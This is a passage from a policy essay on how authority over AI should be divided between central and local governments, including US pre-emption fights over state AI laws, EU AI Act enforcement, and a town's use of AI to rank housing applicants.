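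One town acting alone should be able to start a case. Bavaria needed no other state to challenge the nursing law, and two sheriffs were enough in *Printz*, whereas national parliaments need a third of the votes to make the European Commission review a proposal. Easy access to the courts isn't sufficient, as the French deputies' case suggests, so the law should also require the judge to decide whether a transfer is necessary, not just whether the ministry could reasonably think so. Small towns will need help with legal costs, or the right to bring a case will mostly benefit cities.

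Speed matters more for AI than it did for nurses' training. The German judges took about seventeen months from suspending the nursing law to ruling on it. If a ministry could run the housing list for that long during a case, the town's staff might leave and its system go out of date, and a court victory would come too late. The judge should be able to suspend a transfer at once, with an exception for urgent risks to life, such as a placement close to a violent former partner.

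If the ministry's system is the only one still running on the expiry date, the council will have to renew the arrangement, whatever the law says. The ministry should therefore have to pay for the town to keep ranking a share of cases throughout the period, and return the files in working order before it ends. Another model is a German procedure, introduced in 2006, that lets a state ask the Constitutional Court to declare a federal law no longer necessary, so that the states can replace it. The procedure has seen little use, but without it the centre alone would decide when to give a power back.

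The towns need duties as well. A town that withholds test cases, falsifies its records or pushes applicants onto its neighbours should lose money first, and lose control of the affected task only if the financial penalty fails. Its neighbours, and not only the ministry, should be able to bring a complaint.

How firmly legal restraints bind the central government depends on the country. A federation can put the main terms in its constitution, where an ordinary majority cannot change them. Havering has no such protection, because the British Parliament can repeal any statute that limits a ministry. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not enforce even the statutory statement that Parliament will "not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. An English assignment can still require a minister to publish evidence, consult the councils and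 wait for a vote in Parliament before taking over a list, and courts quash ministers' decisions that skip steps a statute requires. A government could remove those steps, but it would have to do so in public.

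## Who is gaining authority over AI rules in the United States and Europe

Governments are already disputing who controls the rules for AI. The US federal government wants to displace state AI laws, and the European Commission is taking over part of the enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Neither dispute settles who should operate AI systems. If Congress displaced every state AI law, a town could still choose its own model and set its own criteria for housing. The rules would affect the town mainly by determining what its supplier has to test and disclose.

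### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and their subdivisions, including towns, from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Pre-emption, in which central law displaces lower-level law, usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but this bill included no federal rule. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it had no clear exception for a city that wanted to limit its own use of AI.

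The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the removal, objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed protections of its own, so the vote doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

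By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new pre-emption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they then left it out of the annual defence bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, described both sides as "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

### The executive order and the courts

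President Trump responded on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.

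States on that list would lose access to federal broadband funding for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money. Federal grants often come with conditions, but these have little to do with what the grants pay for.

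The order also called for a draft federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and how state governments buy and use AI. The order doesn't extend these exemptions to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban in court, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that an agreement then barred enforcement against xAI until the court ruled on a request to suspend the law. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new federal proposal that month still used it as an example, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration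 targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

Colorado's own legislature therefore gave up the law. The federal lawsuit may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before the order existed.

Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him as saying that the state had passed it "democratically and nearly unanimously".

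The ruling is weak evidence about the balance of power between the federal government and the states. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI based its case on free speech and did not argue that federal law displaced Minnesota's. The judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The company has appealed.

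### Federal floors and ceilings

Only Congress could displace state AI laws wholesale, and in 2026 its members and others produced several proposals to do so.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft (June) | Laws on developing AI, for three years, but not laws on using it | Duties for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models |
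| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House (July) | New duties on frontier developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Published safety plans, licensed auditors and incident reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | State AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Laws on frontier AI, and state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators, and a power to block models through a federal court |
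| NO FAKES Act, introduced in both chambers | Laws on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, except older grounds for suing | A national right to control such copies |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption and strengthened the federal powers.

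The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could adjust. States would lose the power to add duties, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, as Restrepo (2026) explains in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists several narrower bills with pre-emption clauses, including the NO FAKES Act.

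Anthropic's draft bill caused the sharpest argument. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Politico published the company's draft on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws in place. It would also let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department's view.

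A company that distrusts the current administration has reason to want judges involved. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so no other authority could act if the department failed to bring a case or lost it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators either, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including companies' security. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the pre-emption wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

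Most of these proposals would set a ceiling, a federal rule that states can't exceed on the matters it covers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would instead set a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Suppose four states want rules of strictness 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the federal rule is 5. All four get 5 under a ceiling that replaces state law, but 5, 5, 6 and 8 under a floor.

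Democrats won a majority in the House of Representatives in the November elections, which makes a floor more likely than it was. But bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress in January 2027, so Trahan and Obernolte will have to introduce theirs again. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. President Trump could also veto a floor if Congress passed one. The states have kept their formal authority over AI for now, although any that depend on federal grants have a new reason to hesitate before using it.

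### How Europe divides enforcement

The European Union went much further in 2024 by adopting the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. States can't add their own restrictions on matters the Act covers unless it allows them to, as it does for laws that protect workers better. Since then, the dispute has mainly been about when the rules should start to apply and who should enforce them.

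Each member state appoints authorities to supervise AI systems sold or used on its territory, including "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. The Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which many such systems run. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those models' developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act imposes extra duties on models that carry systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, carries such risk.

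The Commission can also overrule national authorities. If one country restricts an AI system and another country or the Commission objects in time, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, the other countries have to act too; otherwise, the first country has to withdraw the restriction.

Under the original division, both the AI Office and national authorities could supervise an AI system that a company built on its own model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office the only supervisor of most of these systems, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

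In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to a stronger role for the AI Office but listed areas where national authorities would stay in charge, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. These exceptions don't follow the spillover test very closely. Border management affects neighbouring countries more than most areas do, but governments are reluctant to give up control of it. The agreement also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so neither level can enforce them until then.

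Suppose a European town buys a system to rank housing applicants, and the law treats it as high-risk. If a local software company built it on another company's model, the national authority supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. If the model's developer also built the housing system, the AI Office may supervise both. The level of government that investigates an error would therefore depend on who made the software, even if the same families faced the same kind of error. The Commission's best defence of this arrangement is that tracing a fault may require access to the model, and 27 national authorities can't all hire people able to examine one. Many states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

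### What a patchwork costs and what it protects

The strongest economic argument for a single set of rules is that compliance has fixed costs. A company that must study fifty laws, file fifty reports and redesign its product for several states pays for this whether it has a thousand customers or a million. In his order, Trump makes this point about start-ups in particular, because they have the fewest customers to spread the cost over.

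To measure the burden of state AI rules, the chief economist of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. He estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, with more than nine tenths of this coming from extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

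The number of laws also overstates the patchwork, because a company could spend far more following two contradictory laws than fifty identical ones. The argument about start-ups hardly applies to frontier rules, since a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can afford lawyers in several states.

The states can reply that they have acted while Congress has not. Lawmakers introduced AI legislation in all fifty states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Illinois passed its frontier bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress had approved the moratorium in 2025, states could not have enforced these laws, and there would still be no federal AI law.

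Experiments in a few states also limit the damage from a bad rule. Colorado could repeal its discrimination law without waiting for anyone else, whereas a mistake in a federal law would affect the whole country until Congress corrected it. This doesn't prove that states learn from experience, though, since Colorado's legislators acted under pressure from companies and the Justice Department. Other states also learn little from an experiment unless someone measures its results.

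### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

If a frontier model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims could live anywhere. California has about 12 per cent of the American population. Suppose a safety rule would prevent harm worth 100 across the country and cost 20, all of it falling on companies in California. A California legislature that counted only its own residents would see a benefit of 12 and reject the rule, even though it is clearly worthwhile for the country.

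A state with no frontier developers might make the opposite mistake and pass a rule that costs far more than it is worth, because people elsewhere would pay. Both kinds of spillover are a reason to decide centrally. They also extend beyond the United States, so even Congress would count only part of the benefit.

A frontier developer is also unlikely to train a different model for each state. If it trains one model to satisfy every state, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for all of them, and a federal floor doesn't change this. In the example of four states wanting 2, 4, 6 and 8, all four get 8. We get these averages if we score each state's loss as the square of its distance from the right level, as in the example of the four towns.

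| Rule that applies everywhere | If the states want the right levels | If every state asks for 3 too little |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-emption without a federal rule) | 30 | 69 |
| 5 (federal ceiling) | 5 | 14 |
| 8 (strictest state decides) | 14 | 5 |

The second column supports industry's complaint that one state can impose its preferences on the others. In the third column, each state requires too little because it ignores harm elsewhere. Following the strictest state then works better than a federal rule of 5 and as well as a federal rule of 8. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on whether Congress would set a strict enough rule and update it as models improve. Pre-emption with no federal rule does worst under both assumptions.

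Catastrophic risk is therefore the clearest case for central rules and enforcement, and the EU's choice to have the AI Office supervise general-purpose models fits it well. But a central authority should have a working rule before it displaces lower-level ones. Until then, state laws are a useful backstop, even though the problem is too large for any single state to handle alone.

### Chatbots used by children

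A chatbot that encourages a child in Utah to hide an eating disorder harms mainly that child and the people nearby. Parents in different states may disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old should use a companion chatbot. A company can adjust its service by state, so stricter rules in Utah don't have to change what a teenager sees in Oregon.

A federal floor works better here than it does for frontier models. If companies can follow each state's rule separately, the four states get 5, 5, 6 and 8. Their average loss is 2.5, half the loss under a uniform rule of 5. The loss would be zero if each state set its own rule, but a floor protects children whose state has not acted and gives companies one basic design to build.

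The KIDS Act, which the House passed on 29 June 2026, includes a bill requiring chatbots to tell children clearly that they are talking to an AI. Parents everywhere probably want that, so it makes sense as a national minimum. Age checks are more divisive because they can require adults to prove who they are, and some states might reasonably choose stricter ones than others.

Some rules about children's chatbots have larger spillovers across state lines. Another House bill, for example, would ban companies from training chatbots on children's conversations. Training on those conversations would affect the model for users in every state, and a company can't easily remove the effects for just one state. Congress therefore has a better reason to set a single rule for training than for what a chatbot may say to a child.

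### A city's own use of AI

When a city uses AI to rank housing applicants or schedule repairs, most of the benefits and errors stay within the city. Residents can question the officials who chose the system and vote against the councillors who approved it. Differences between cities' systems add little cost for a national developer, because each city is another customer with its own settings. The case for federal control is weakest for these local uses. Trump's order partly reflects this by directing officials not to propose pre-empting states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI.

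That exemption only protects states from Congress. A state legislature could still require all its cities to use an AI system that the state has picked, even if it let every agency choose its own. The city would then lose more control over its housing list than it would have lost under either the moratorium or the FRONTIER Act.

A higher level of government can still set minimum standards for how applicants are treated, as the AI Act does, and the city can meet them with its own model and criteria. Residence rules affect families in neighbouring cities, but a regional agreement on housing would deal with that better than a national law on AI.
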